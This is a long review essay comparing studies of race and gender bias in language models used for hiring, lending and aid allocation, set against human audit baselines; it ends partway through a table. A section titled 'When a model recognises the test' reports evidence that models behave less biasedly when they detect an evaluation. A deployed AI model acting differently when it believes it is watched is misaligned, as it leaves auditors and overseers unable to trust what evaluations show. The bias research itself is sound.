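Gao and colleagues say that models that favour Black-sounding names also tend to favour women, and they interpret this as a sign that one mechanism drives both preferences. Across the thirteen models, the correlation between the racial and gender gaps is about 0.3, but it drops to roughly zero when GPT-3.5 is excluded. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest gender gap and no clear racial gap.

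### The evidence from 2023

The claim of a reversal depends on how earlier models behaved, but the evidence here covers only one earlier model, GPT-3.5, and researchers disagree about it. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, also found that GPT-3.5 gave Black men lower scores. But compared with White men, it gave White women 0.22 points more out of 100 and Black women 0.38 points more, which contradicts the preference for men that Gao and colleagues found. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two more résumé-screening studies of the same version of GPT-3.5, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found neither.

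The preference for women also seems to predate 2024. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested older models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 120 real résumés. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé.

The claim of a reversal is weaker for gender than for race, because some models from 2023 already favoured women and human employers may not have favoured men. In the human audits that Wang and colleagues use as their benchmark, employers favoured women by about 4%.

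### Stated race and gender in 177 occupations

Wang and colleagues covered a much wider range of jobs and stated race and gender outright among each candidate's personal details. They used a US government database of job requirements to generate 100 candidates for each of 177 occupations, which together account for nearly half of US employment. They wrote each résumé in several versions that differed only in the personal details, then drew 400 pairs of different candidates per occupation. Each of the 29 models chose between two candidates 70,800 times.

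The two candidates in a pair differ in their qualifications as well as in race or gender, so a raw count of who won would mix these up. The researchers separated them with a regression:

ln(odds of choosing candidate 1 over candidate 2) = β × (difference in group) + δ × (difference in qualifications) + λ × (difference in position).

The 20 post-trained models chose women 13% more often than equally qualified men (β = 0.119) and Black candidates 8% more often than equally qualified White ones (β = 0.079). These percentages come from e^β, where β measures the effect of belonging to a group when qualifications and résumé order are equal. At that rate, Black candidates would win about 52 of every 100 head-to-head choices against equally qualified White candidates. Being a woman helped a candidate about as much as one more year of education, and being Black about as much as eight more months of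 education.

All 20 post-trained models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates. The agreement is striking because the models come from five developers and range from 3 billion to 235 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

### Why the other hiring tests differ

Most other hiring tests also find that models favour women, but by very different amounts. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked which candidate was better qualified. Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women. When Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels, and each label stood for each gender equally often, the difference disappeared, so the names had caused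 it.

Rozado then had the models score the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10. Women still scored higher on average, but only negligibly, and no single model showed a significant gap. The likely reason is that a slight preference is enough to decide a forced choice between two similar candidates but barely changes a score. This would help explain why Gao and colleagues, who showed models one applicant at a time, mostly found gender gaps of under two points.

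Adding a line with the candidate's gender also widened the gap in Rozado's test, raising the share of women chosen from 56.9% to 58.9%.

The order of the candidates, though irrelevant to their merit, affected the models' choices more than gender did. The models Rozado tested chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time. *Fragile preferences*, a study of such order effects, found that GPT-4o-mini chose women 54.8% of the time, but chose the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. Swapping the order, as Rozado did, prevents this effect from creating a false gender gap. But if position decides most choices, gender can only affect the rest, and a model with a weaker order effect might show a larger gender gap.

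For race, the forced-choice evidence is weaker. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, also from 2026, Rozado asked 20 models to choose between two people in situations such as mortgage applications and university admissions. When being chosen was good for the person, the models chose women 56.4% of the time. They chose White candidates very slightly less often than others, and this difference disappeared when only names signalled ethnicity. This result conflicts less with Wang and colleagues' than it seems to, because their "8% more often" means only 52 choices in a hundred.

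When being chosen was bad for the person, as with a layoff or an eviction, the models in Rozado's experiment picked men 51.3% of the time, which is close to even. If the models generally preferred women, they should have picked men for layoffs about as often as they picked women for promotions. The preference may apply only when the models hand out benefits, or they may decide more carefully when their choice would harm someone, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

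The findings differ most for Black men. The published version of An and colleagues' *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* covers five models from 2024 or earlier. All five favoured women, but most gave Black men lower scores than equally qualified White men. Averaging over men and women would have hidden much of this gap, because Black women scored highest. Wang and colleagues tested whether the effect of race differs between men and women and found no sign that it does, so in their data Black men do better than White men. Gao and colleagues don't report racial gaps separately for men and women.

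The difference might come from the age of the models or from the design of the tests. An and colleagues asked for scores and signalled race through names, while Wang and colleagues forced a choice and stated race outright. The two teams had no model in common. Until someone runs both tests on the same models, it is safer to say that newer models favour Black applicants on average than to say that they favour Black men.

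Results from real application materials mostly match those from invented ones. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* used real applications for teaching jobs, and Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that the models rated women and people of colour more favourably. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), however, found exceptions when it compared résumés with names to copies without them. One Claude model gave higher scores to Black, Hispanic and White names alike on two of the résumés, while a Gemini model gave lower scores to all three groups on another. In those cases, the models seem to have responded more to the presence of a name than to the race it suggested.

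All these prompts are much barer than the ones an employer would write. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether adding realistic detail changes the results. With simple prompts, the models showed almost no racial gap. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates over White ones by 6 to 9 points, and the gap for a model from the French company Mistral grew from 2 points to 11. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates and women.

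These are the largest gaps in favour of Black candidates in any of the studies here. The company's own language about diversity doesn't seem to explain them, because they stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks removed it from Meta's text. But every prompt also told the model not to discriminate. The experiment had no version without that instruction, which may itself push a model towards Black candidates and women once the task becomes more complicated.

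The models' written reasons did not reveal this bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An employer who checks for bias by reading a model's explanations would probably miss it.

If newer models do reverse the human pattern in hiring, the reversal doesn't necessarily extend to pay. Gerszberg and colleagues found that most of the models that favoured women in hiring also proposed lower pay for them, though the overall difference was under three cents on the dollar. Keita and colleagues also found that newer models gave higher salary estimates for men.

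### Before and after post-training

Several of these researchers suspect that post-training caused the reversal. In VoxDev, An and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcompensated when trying to remove bias. Gao and colleagues think that post-training first pushed models past equal treatment and then, as the techniques improved, back towards it. Rozado notes that pre-training could also be responsible, since much of the text comes from media and academic institutions with their own views on social justice.

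Of these researchers, only Wang and colleagues test the idea directly, by comparing their ten pairs of pre-trained and post-trained models. The two versions in a pair share a design and pre-training, so a difference in their choices should come from post-training. The table shows how strongly each characteristic affected the choice, on the same logarithmic scale as before.

| Characteristic | Before post-training | After post-training | Increase |
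|---|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0 times |
| Black instead of White | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1 times |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5 times |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3 times |

Wang and colleagues report the first two rows as increases of 396% and 413%, and correctly conclude that post-training amplifies the role of race and gender in hiring. It also amplifies the role of education and experience almost as much. The pre-trained models chose nearly at random, and post-training led them to base their choices on the résumés' contents.

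Post-training barely changed the effects of gender and race relative to the effect of education. Being a woman had the same effect as about 1.2 extra years of education before post-training and 1.3 after, and being Black had the same effect as about 0.9 years before and 1.0 after. The figures from before post-training are imprecise because all the effects were so small at that stage. But the pre-trained models already slightly favoured women and Black candidates, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training reversed a preference for White men.

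Amplification alone can't explain the results for gender. The pre-trained models showed no preference for women in the occupations with the fewest women, and a preference of about 0.05 in those with the most. If post-training had only multiplied existing tendencies by four or five, that gap would have grown to 0.2 or more. Instead it stayed about the same, and a preference for women of about 0.11 appeared even in the occupations with the fewest women. So post-training probably added a general preference for women. The equivalent figures for race are too uncertain to show whether the same happened there.

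### The training data and the model's internals

To find out what in post-training might cause this, Wang and colleagues looked at the safety examples in the data for Olmo-3. Some of the examples that mention gender or race also argue for a group's equal standing, and the researchers suspect that these teach models to favour that group.

Disability offers a way to test this explanation. The models chose candidates with a reported disability about 6% less often than other candidates, and post-training widened this gap. If examples about equality produce the advantages, fewer of them should be about disability. Wang and colleagues found 34% fewer examples about disability than about gender, and 40% fewer than about race.

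The number of supportive examples only loosely matches the size of each group's advantage. Slightly more of the examples concern race than gender, yet women have a larger advantage than Black candidates. Having fewer supportive examples would explain a smaller gain from post-training for disabled candidates, but not their loss. Amplification explains the loss more easily, because the pre-trained models already penalised disability.

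Wang and colleagues also looked inside the models. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers took 1,770 pairs of candidates described as White men without disabilities and changed one detail of the first candidate, for example from "male" to "female". At each layer, they measured how far the change moved the activations towards choosing the first candidate over the second. They did this for a post-trained version of Olmo-3 and its pre-trained version, and subtracted one result from the other.

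Post-training made almost no difference in the early layers. By the final layer, it had shifted the effect of being a woman by 0.27 and the effect of being Black by 0.44, both towards being chosen. It shifted the effect of disability by 0.08 in the opposite direction. These results show where in the model the preference forms, but they are an internal measure of the same change in behaviour and don't identify which training examples produced it.

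Karvonen and Marks went a step further and intervened in the activations. They averaged a model's activations for texts about White people and for texts about Black people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction that represents race. They then moved every activation to the midpoint along that direction. If *v* is an activation, *u* is the direction (scaled to length one) and *b* is the midpoint, the new activation is

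v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far *v* lies along *u*. The formula removes the information about race that lies along this direction and leaves everything else alone. They did the same for gender. In four open models, this cut gaps of up to 11 points to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It even worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college, although the researchers had found the direction using other texts.

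This is good evidence that these models represent race internally and that this representation affects their decisions. But Karvonen and Marks studied only finished models, so their results don't show when in training the preference arose.

Repeating Olmo-3's post-training without the examples about race and gender, to see whether the advantages shrink, would test the data explanation directly. Wang and colleagues didn't do this. Their comparisons of models before and after post-training show that post-training as a whole makes race and gender matter more to a model's choices, but the role of the equality examples is still a hypothesis.

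### The change since 2023

Even if post-training causes today's preferences, it may not explain why models changed after 2023. GPT-3.5 also went through post-training, including training on human feedback, and Hofmann and colleagues found that it associated the word "Black" with more favourable adjectives than its predecessor did. Yet GPT-3.5 still favoured White-sounding names in the test by Gao and colleagues. Post-training alone therefore doesn't make a model favour Black applicants, and it can explain the shift only if something about it changed around 2024.

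That is plausible, but newer models also differ from GPT-3.5 in size, design and pre-training text, and OpenAI has released neither GPT-3.5's pre-trained version nor its training data. There is also no clear trend after 2024. Gao and colleagues see OpenAI's models moving towards neutrality, from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4-mini. But the newest model in their study, GLM-5.1 from the Chinese company Zhipu, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has the largest, while its much bigger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, has no clear gap.

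The ten pairs that Wang and colleagues compared can't provide this missing evidence either, because all of them date from 2024 or later. An older open model such as Llama 2 could. Meta released both its pre-trained and chat versions in 2023, so researchers could give them the same hiring test as a newer pair. If post-training shifted Llama 2's choices towards White applicants, or didn't change them, but shifted newer models' choices towards Black applicants, that would be evidence that a change in post-training caused the reversal. If it also shifted Llama 2's choices towards Black applicants, the reversal would need another explanation, perhaps something about GPT-3.5 itself.

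## The case that measured bias depends mostly on the test

Studies of model bias often contradict each other, and they usually differ in several ways at once: the models, the résumés, the cues for race or gender, and the question the model has to answer. The third view is that these differences cause most of the contradictions, and that the format of the question, the cue, the order of the candidates and chance affect an audit's result at least as much as race or gender does.

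A mild version of this claim is hard to dispute. The strong version is that recent models have hardly any demographic preferences and that audits create most of the bias they report. If so, changing only the test should change which group is favored, and a careful test should find no bias. There is some evidence for both predictions, but less than the headline results suggest.

### Rating, ranking and dividing money

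*FairFund-Bench*, published by Martin Lukk in July 2026, provides the best evidence that a test's format can change the direction of bias. Lukk wrote 75 short appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, and signed them with names that signalled race and gender. Fourteen models used the same appeals in three tasks. They rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among several claimants.

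When rating appeals, the models scored Black claimants 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When ranking appeals, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions below White ones and Hispanic claimants 0.044 positions below, though the Hispanic gap could be due to chance. Black claimants had no advantage or disadvantage in the rankings. Only Asian claimants therefore saw a clear reversal, and it was tiny, equivalent to losing one place in every fifteen rankings.

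The money task gave a more striking result. Transparent sets repeated one appeal under different names, while disguised sets gave each name a different appeal. Lukk rotated the pairings in the disguised sets so that the effect of race showed up only across many sets. The typical model split the money equally in every transparent set that varied race, but in only 2% of the disguised ones. The average gap between White claimants and other groups was $36 in transparent sets and $121 in disguised ones. But these figures count a gap in either direction as positive, so random differences between groups can't cancel out, and some of the increase may be noise that appears once a model stops splitting equally.

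A test's format can also change the size of a gap without changing the underlying preference. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Havinga asked one of them who wrote a child's phrase that gave no clue to gender. On average, the model rated "girl" only slightly more probable than "boy", at 59%, but when it chose one of the two, it chose "girl" 89% of the time. Yes-or-no decisions and forced choices can exaggerate a slight preference in the same way.

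### Hiring, lending and triage

In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also appears in decisions that regulators watch. They put the same 40 names on applicant files for hiring, lending and emergency triage, with 12 files for each. Five current models rated each file, gave a yes-or-no decision and ranked files in groups of four. The tests took 40,726 requests in all, including follow-ups.

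The main question, fixed in advance, was whether Black job applicants do better in ratings than in rankings. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.17. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Without that correction, 36 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false alarms even if there were no bias.

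A result like this can mean that there is no gap or that the study was too small to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran used two methods to distinguish these possibilities. In the first, they altered the triage rankings to add a disparity of known size and checked whether their analysis recovered it. The analysis estimated an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Their analysis would therefore detect a large bias but could miss one as small as those in dispute.

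The second method was an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rule out a gap of a chosen size. The researcher picks a margin beforehand and checks whether the whole range

estimate ± 1.645 × standard error

falls inside it. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from Lukk's results: 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. After they collected extra hiring rankings, the range was 0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027, or −0.036 to +0.052 positions, which is inside the margin.

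Vohra and Ravikiran's test rules out less than it seems to. Its ranking margin is the penalty Lukk found for Asian claimants, but the test compares Black applicants with White ones, and Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran also allowed ties, so a penalty might still appear when a model must rank everyone without them. The smallest ranking gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, at least twice the margin.

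For hiring ratings, the range is about 0.01 to 0.08 points in favour of Black applicants, which excludes both zero and an advantage as large as Lukk's. Lending ratings favoured Black applicants by a similar amount, 0.045 points. Neither result is statistically significant after correction for 36 tests, but together they look more like a small preference than no preference, a reading that Vohra and Ravikiran allow.

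### Who comes first on the list

In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the order in which candidates were listed affected their rankings about as much as race or gender did. Being listed first moved a candidate up 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 standard deviations for the largest demographic gap. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so the study's conclusion that verdicts reflect the audit "more than demographic bias" is too strong.

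The order of the candidates mattered more than their gender in Rozado's forced-choice tests, and *Fragile preferences* warns that ranking tasks are especially prone to order effects. Auditors can rotate the candidates, but an employer may run a list only once, which gives the first candidate an advantage whatever their race. That advantage becomes racial bias only if the order is related to race, as it might be in an alphabetical list of surnames.

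Vohra and Ravikiran also found a false racial gap in their own data. With one rewording of the instructions, Black-sounding names seemed to score 0.32 standard deviations lower. Their schedule had paired those names with weaker applications, which had also scored lower under the original wording. When they compared the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

### Running the same CV twice

Models often give different answers to identical requests, and this random variation can be large. In November 2026, Muhammad Uzair Ul Haq and colleagues reported in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* how four models scored 572 CVs in 11 occupations. They shortlisted the five highest-scoring CVs in each occupation and repeated the process seven times without changing anything. In a typical run, an average of 18.3% of the candidates on GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlists dropped out. For the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the figure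 was 29.6%, or about one and a half candidates out of five.

The effects of demographic edits would look alarming without these reruns. When Ul Haq and colleagues added the line "Ethnicity: Asian" to shortlisted CVs, GPT-6 Luna dropped half of them, but it also dropped 39% when the line was "Ethnicity: White". Across all the edits, Luna dropped 24.5% to 50.0% of the CVs and Sol dropped 3.7% to 14.8%. Neither model's scores differed significantly between groups.

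The comparison with the noise floor is approximate. The models rescored every CV in the reruns but only the edited CV in the demographic tests, so those shortlists had less room to change. This probably explains why Sol's shortlists changed less after an edit than after a plain rerun.

Ul Haq and colleagues also tested two decision models, JEV and Laya. JEV was much steadier, with 2.9% of its shortlist changing between runs, so small gaps became visible. Out of 100 points, it gave CVs with Black names 0.24 more than those with White names, and CVs with Asian names 0.11 fewer. Laya gave identical answers on every run, but adding one line to a CV, even "Gender: Male", removed 12% to 24% of shortlisted candidates. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), by Preethi Seshadri and colleagues, found that models that retrieve résumés can be as sensitive to non-demographic edits as to demographic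 ones. Auditors should therefore test the effect of irrelevant edits as well as rerunning the model.

It is tempting to conclude that a model is fair if changing the name alters its answer no more often than a rerun does. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show why this is wrong. If a model says yes with probability *p*, two runs on the same input disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). If a different name changes the probability by δ, the two versions disagree with probability

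average of the two noise floors + δ².

Suppose a model says yes to one group 50% of the time and to an equally qualified group 60% of the time. Rerunning the same prompt changes the answer 50% of the time for the first group and 48% for the second. These rates average 49%, and the square of the 10-point gap between the groups adds 1%. Swapping the name therefore changes the answer 50% of the time, as often as rerunning the first group's prompt, even though the second group gets ten more yeses per hundred.

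To distinguish bias from noise, researchers can count the changes in each direction, as McNemar's test does. Noise can hide a small bias or make a single decision look biased, but it doesn't produce a consistent preference over thousands of pairs, such as the one Gao and colleagues found in GLM-5.1.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces the noise but doesn't always remove it. Bellibatlu and colleagues reran 16 patient cases on six models at default settings and found noise floors from 2.5% to 23.7%. Temperature zero eliminated the disagreements in three of the four models they ran on their own computer, but a model they reached over the internet still varied slightly. Some audits now routinely measure the noise floor, including *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026).

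### Different cues for the same group

Some conflicts between studies come from how they signal race. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, ran 14.8 million prompts in which a user asked three models whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law. They signalled the user's race by a name, by dialect, by earlier conversations with users of that race, or by stating it.

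The type of cue used to signal a user's race affected the advice more than the race itself did. Changes in advice were very similar for Black and White users with the same type of cue (a correlation of 0.98), but less similar for users of the same race with different cues (0.66). In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions. An auditor who used only one cue would have reached a different result from the majority of cues about a third of the time on race and a little under a quarter of the time on gender.

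These reversals can be very small. Tonneau and colleagues used close to a million prompts for most tasks and cues, so even minor gaps in opposite directions count as a reversal. The gaps for names and past conversations were mostly near zero. The cues whose results disagreed with the rest were usually dialect and past conversations. Three lists of names with little overlap gave almost identical results, so the choice of names probably doesn't explain why name-based hiring audits have conflicting results.

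Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, reached a milder conclusion after comparing six persona cues in seven older models. The overall pattern of answers was mostly similar across cues, but the choice of cue could still change the findings about bias. More explicit cues tended to produce larger gaps.

Cues differ partly in how clearly they signal race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify the user's race, it correctly identified Black users 99% of the time when the prompt stated their race. It did so only 9% to 36% of the time from names, depending on the list, and less than 2% of the time from past conversations. The model could answer "unknown", so these figures may understate how often it could infer race. Still, a name test may find no bias only because the model rarely inferred race from the names.

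Cues also carry other information. OLMo2 7B, a small open model, never identified users who wrote in African American English as Black, but had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. It must have been reacting to the wording itself, which supports the suspicion that part of the dialect penalty in other studies isn't about race.

### When a model recognises the test

If models behave better when they can tell they are being tested, an audit that finds no bias is weak evidence of how they behave in use. Lukk suspects this explains the equal splits in transparent sets. When claimants differed in the reason for their need instead of in their names, the models rarely split the money equally.

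Vohra and Ravikiran's results suggest a simpler explanation. Their models tied every set of candidates who differed only in race, but also every set who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The candidates were equally good and the instructions allowed ties, so a tie was the right answer. Unlike a hobby, the reason for someone's need is relevant to how much they should get. Lukk accepts that equal splitting may be correct, but notes that a fair model should also be fair when the comparison is less obvious.

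It is hard to measure whether a model has recognised a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier request and asked what it was for. Given a list of options, the models picked "fairness test" for all the transparent sets and 70% of the disguised ones. But they also picked it for 74% of the sets with no racial comparison at all, so the list probably suggested the answer. When the models answered in their own words instead, they described 89% of the transparent sets as fairness tests, but only 2% of the disguised ones.

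There is better evidence that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, though not yet for race in hiring. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied how a model's own values influence its answers. Adding a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced this bias in almost every model tested. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, found that six older models used "they" more and "he" less when a prompt looked like a test of gender bias. However, some of their prompts also changed the question itself, for example by asking for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a word. Gao and Kreiss also say that the shift does not necessarily mean that the models recognised the test.

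Models' ability to recognize tests is a good reason to distrust undisguised comparisons, but it doesn't explain all the null results. Vohra and Ravikiran still found no racial gap in the disguised hiring rankings, which the models almost never described as tests. Without prompting, the models also never described an application shown on its own as a test, although some often did when given a list of options.

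### Small gaps in large samples

Studies that seem to disagree may have measured similar gaps with different precision. The table compares gaps in yes-or-no hiring decisions, in percentage points. In the last row, the models answered by calling a software function instead of writing 1 or 0.

| Test | Size | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 24,024 pairs | 3.01, favouring Black-sounding names | 2.51 to 3.50, favouring Black-sounding names |
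| Gao and colleagues, Qwen3.5-397B | 24,024 pairs | 1.04, favouring Black-sounding names | 0.73 to 1.32, favouring Black-sounding names |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini | 24,024 pairs | 0.14, favouring Black-sounding names | from 0.21 favouring White-sounding names to 0.48 favouring Black-sounding names |
| Vohra and Ravikiran, five models, written answer | 600 decisions per race | 0.2, favouring White-sounding names | from 0.5 favouring White-sounding names to 0.2 favouring Black-sounding names |
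| Vohra and Ravikiran, five models, function call | 300 decisions per race | 1.5, favouring Black-sounding names | from 1.2 favouring White-sounding names to 4.2 favouring Black-sounding names |

Sample size affects whether a study detects a gap as small as Qwen3.5-397B's. Swapping the name changed the model's answer in 5.6% of pairs. With *n* pairs, the standard error of the gap is about √(0.056 / *n*), which is 0.15 points for 24,024 pairs but 1.1 points for 480. With 480 pairs, the confidence interval around the same gap would run from about 1 point in favour of White-sounding names to 3 points in favour of Black-sounding ones, and the researchers would report no significant bias. They would need about 4,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For the same reason, the function-call result is consistent with every gap in the table.

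The two studies' written answers are harder to reconcile. The thirteen newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured Black-sounding names by about 0.8 points on average, well outside Vohra and Ravikiran's interval, which is surprisingly narrow for such a small test. With 600 decisions per race, a gap of 0.2 points is about one decision, so the models seem to have given each file nearly the same answer whatever the name. This is probably because few of the 12 hiring files were borderline, and a slight preference can change only a close decision. In Gao and colleagues' larger and more varied test, swapping the name changed between 2% and 15% of answers. Vohra and Ravikiran's null result is therefore good evidence that names don't change clear decisions, but weak evidence about whether they change close ones.

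Both studies included Qwen3.5-397B, so it would be a good model for checking this explanation. Researchers could give it Gao and colleagues' profiles in each of Vohra and Ravikiran's formats. If the gap depends on close decisions, it should appear mainly in profiles the model sometimes accepts and sometimes rejects.

Other apparent conflicts disappear when the intervals are compared. On the log scale that Wang and colleagues used, Black candidates had an advantage of 0.038 in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring rankings, with an interval from −0.156 to +0.202 that easily includes the 0.079 Wang and colleagues found. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's appeals to their five models, Asian claimants ranked 0.064 positions behind White ones, almost exactly the 0.067 that Lukk found. The gap wasn't significant in this smaller sample.

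Some preferences persist across test formats, which counts against the strong version of the view. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), anonymised résumés hinted at ethnicity only through subtle cultural details. Chinese and White candidates tended to rank highest and Indian and Malay candidates lowest, both when models compared candidates directly and when they scored and shortlisted them. Havinga found that five of six decision models, including JEV, favoured women by at most 1.5 percentage points across 70 kinds of decision. Ul Haq and colleagues also found that JEV slightly favoured women when it scored CVs.

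The clearest remaining difference in direction is between hiring, where most recent models favour women, and pay, where Keita and colleagues found a gap of 1.0% to 2.8% in favour of men. The pay gap appeared in all ten combinations of model and recruiter role and held across 48 ways of analysing the data, but it depended partly on the prompt. When only the name, title and pronouns differed, three of four models favoured men in the role of an ordinary recruiter, but only one did in the role of a senior expert. Choosing a candidate and setting a salary are different decisions, so the difference need not be an artefact of the test. An employer who used a model for both could shortlist women slightly more often and offer them slightly less.

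## Which human results a model should be compared with

Measures of human bias also depend on the test. In US experiments since 2001, applicants with White-sounding names have received from 9% to 50% more callbacks than equally qualified applicants with Black-sounding names. Some experiments on gender have found that employers prefer men, and others that they prefer women. A researcher who asks whether a model is more biased than people therefore has to choose the people, the task and the scale for measuring the gap, and for at least one model the choice of scale alone determines the answer.

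### Three ways to compare

The easiest way to compare a model with people is to test the model and set its results beside published human results, as Wang and colleagues do for their 29 models. Published audits are strong evidence about people because the employers thought the applications were real and did not know they were being studied. But the model's task usually differs from the employers' in many ways, and any of these could cause part of the difference in results.

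The comparison is closer when a model is given the materials from an earlier human study. Vitali and Banaji did this with their doctor and nurse puzzles, and medical researchers have done it with patient cases. Gao and colleagues came close to doing this in hiring. They took the names and the procedure for building work histories from the audit that Kline, Rose and Walters report in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), and they sampled postings from a similar mix of firms. But the postings were new, and the model saw only four facts about each job.

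Even an exact rerun of a human study compares a new model with human answers as old as the original study. The model's pre-training data may also include discussions of the study. Names such as Lakisha and Jamal now appear in many discussions of hiring discrimination, and a model could treat them differently for that reason.

Researchers can also recruit people to judge the same files as the model at the same time. This removes most differences in materials and date, and both can be asked the same question in the same words. But the participants know they are in a study and have no job to fill, so they may be more careful about race than they would be at work. The method also needs many decisions, which are harder to collect from people than from a model. For example, if recruiters say yes to about 24% of applicants and favour White-sounding names by 2.1 percentage points, as in the audit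 by Kline and colleagues, an experiment would need roughly 13,000 separate decisions for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. That would take 650 recruiters judging 20 files each.

### An audit of 108 large employers

Kline and colleagues ran the largest of the human audits described here, from October 2019 into 2021, with a pause early in the Covid-19 pandemic. They chose 108 employers from among the largest US companies (the Fortune 500) and their subsidiaries. For each employer, they aimed to find 125 entry-level jobs, all in different counties. Most jobs received eight applications, sent in pairs a day or two apart. One application in each pair had a Black-sounding name and the other had a White-sounding name. Because they applied to each company many times, they could estimate each employer's bias as well as the average.

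Researchers sent 83,643 applications. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 23.0% of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

The racial gap varied widely between firms. Its standard deviation across firms was 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. The 20% of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly include about one firm at most. Gaps were larger in car sales and services and in some kinds of retail, and much smaller at firms that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers.

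For gender, the average gap was almost exactly zero, and the data rule out one larger than about 0.6 points in either direction. But some firms clearly favoured men and others women, and the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across firms. If the gaps follow a bell curve around zero, the typical firm favours one sex by about two points.

"The average employer" and "a typical employer" are therefore different baselines. Nine of the twelve newer models in Gao and colleagues' gender test had gaps of less than one point. Most of them are more biased than the average across the 108 firms, which is zero, but less biased than a typical firm. The average is the better baseline for someone who applies widely, since firms' opposite preferences partly cancel out. A company that wants to replace its own recruiters needs to know how biased those recruiters are.

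Averages can also hide how race and gender combine. In the same audit, a woman's name slightly raised the contact rate for White applicants and slightly lowered it for Black applicants, so Black women received the fewest contacts. In the model tests by An and colleagues, Black women received the highest scores.

### What the pooled evidence adds on race

Wang and colleagues take their human figures from a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one average. Its working version, *The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021), covers 306 experiments and more than 900,000 fictitious job applications. Nearly two thirds of the experiments are from Europe. In the working version, Black applicants received 36% fewer positive replies than applicants from the majority group. Wang and colleagues cite 32% from the published version.

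That estimate pools different countries. With outliers removed, the working version shows 44% fewer positive replies for Black applicants in Europe and 32% fewer in the Americas. It also finds that ethnic discrimination declined in Europe between 2006 and 2020 but not in the Americas. *Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026), a newer meta-analysis of studies published up to 2024, again finds a clear racial and ethnic penalty in hiring, larger than the one in rental housing.

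Pooled averages may overstate discrimination, because a small study that finds a large gap is more likely to be published than one that finds no gap. Devos and colleagues found that less precise studies did report larger racial gaps, but the penalty remained after they corrected for publication bias.

Even so, publication bias is probably not the main reason the pooled estimate is so much larger than the one from Kline and colleagues. They compare their result with those of two other fairly recent US experiments, by Nunley and others and by Agan and Starr. The table also includes Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment in Boston and Chicago. The callback rates in the two middle rows are calculated from the reported gaps.

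| US experiment | Rate for Black-sounding names | Gap favouring White-sounding names | Log ratio (Black rate over White rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 6.45% | 3.2 points | −0.40 |
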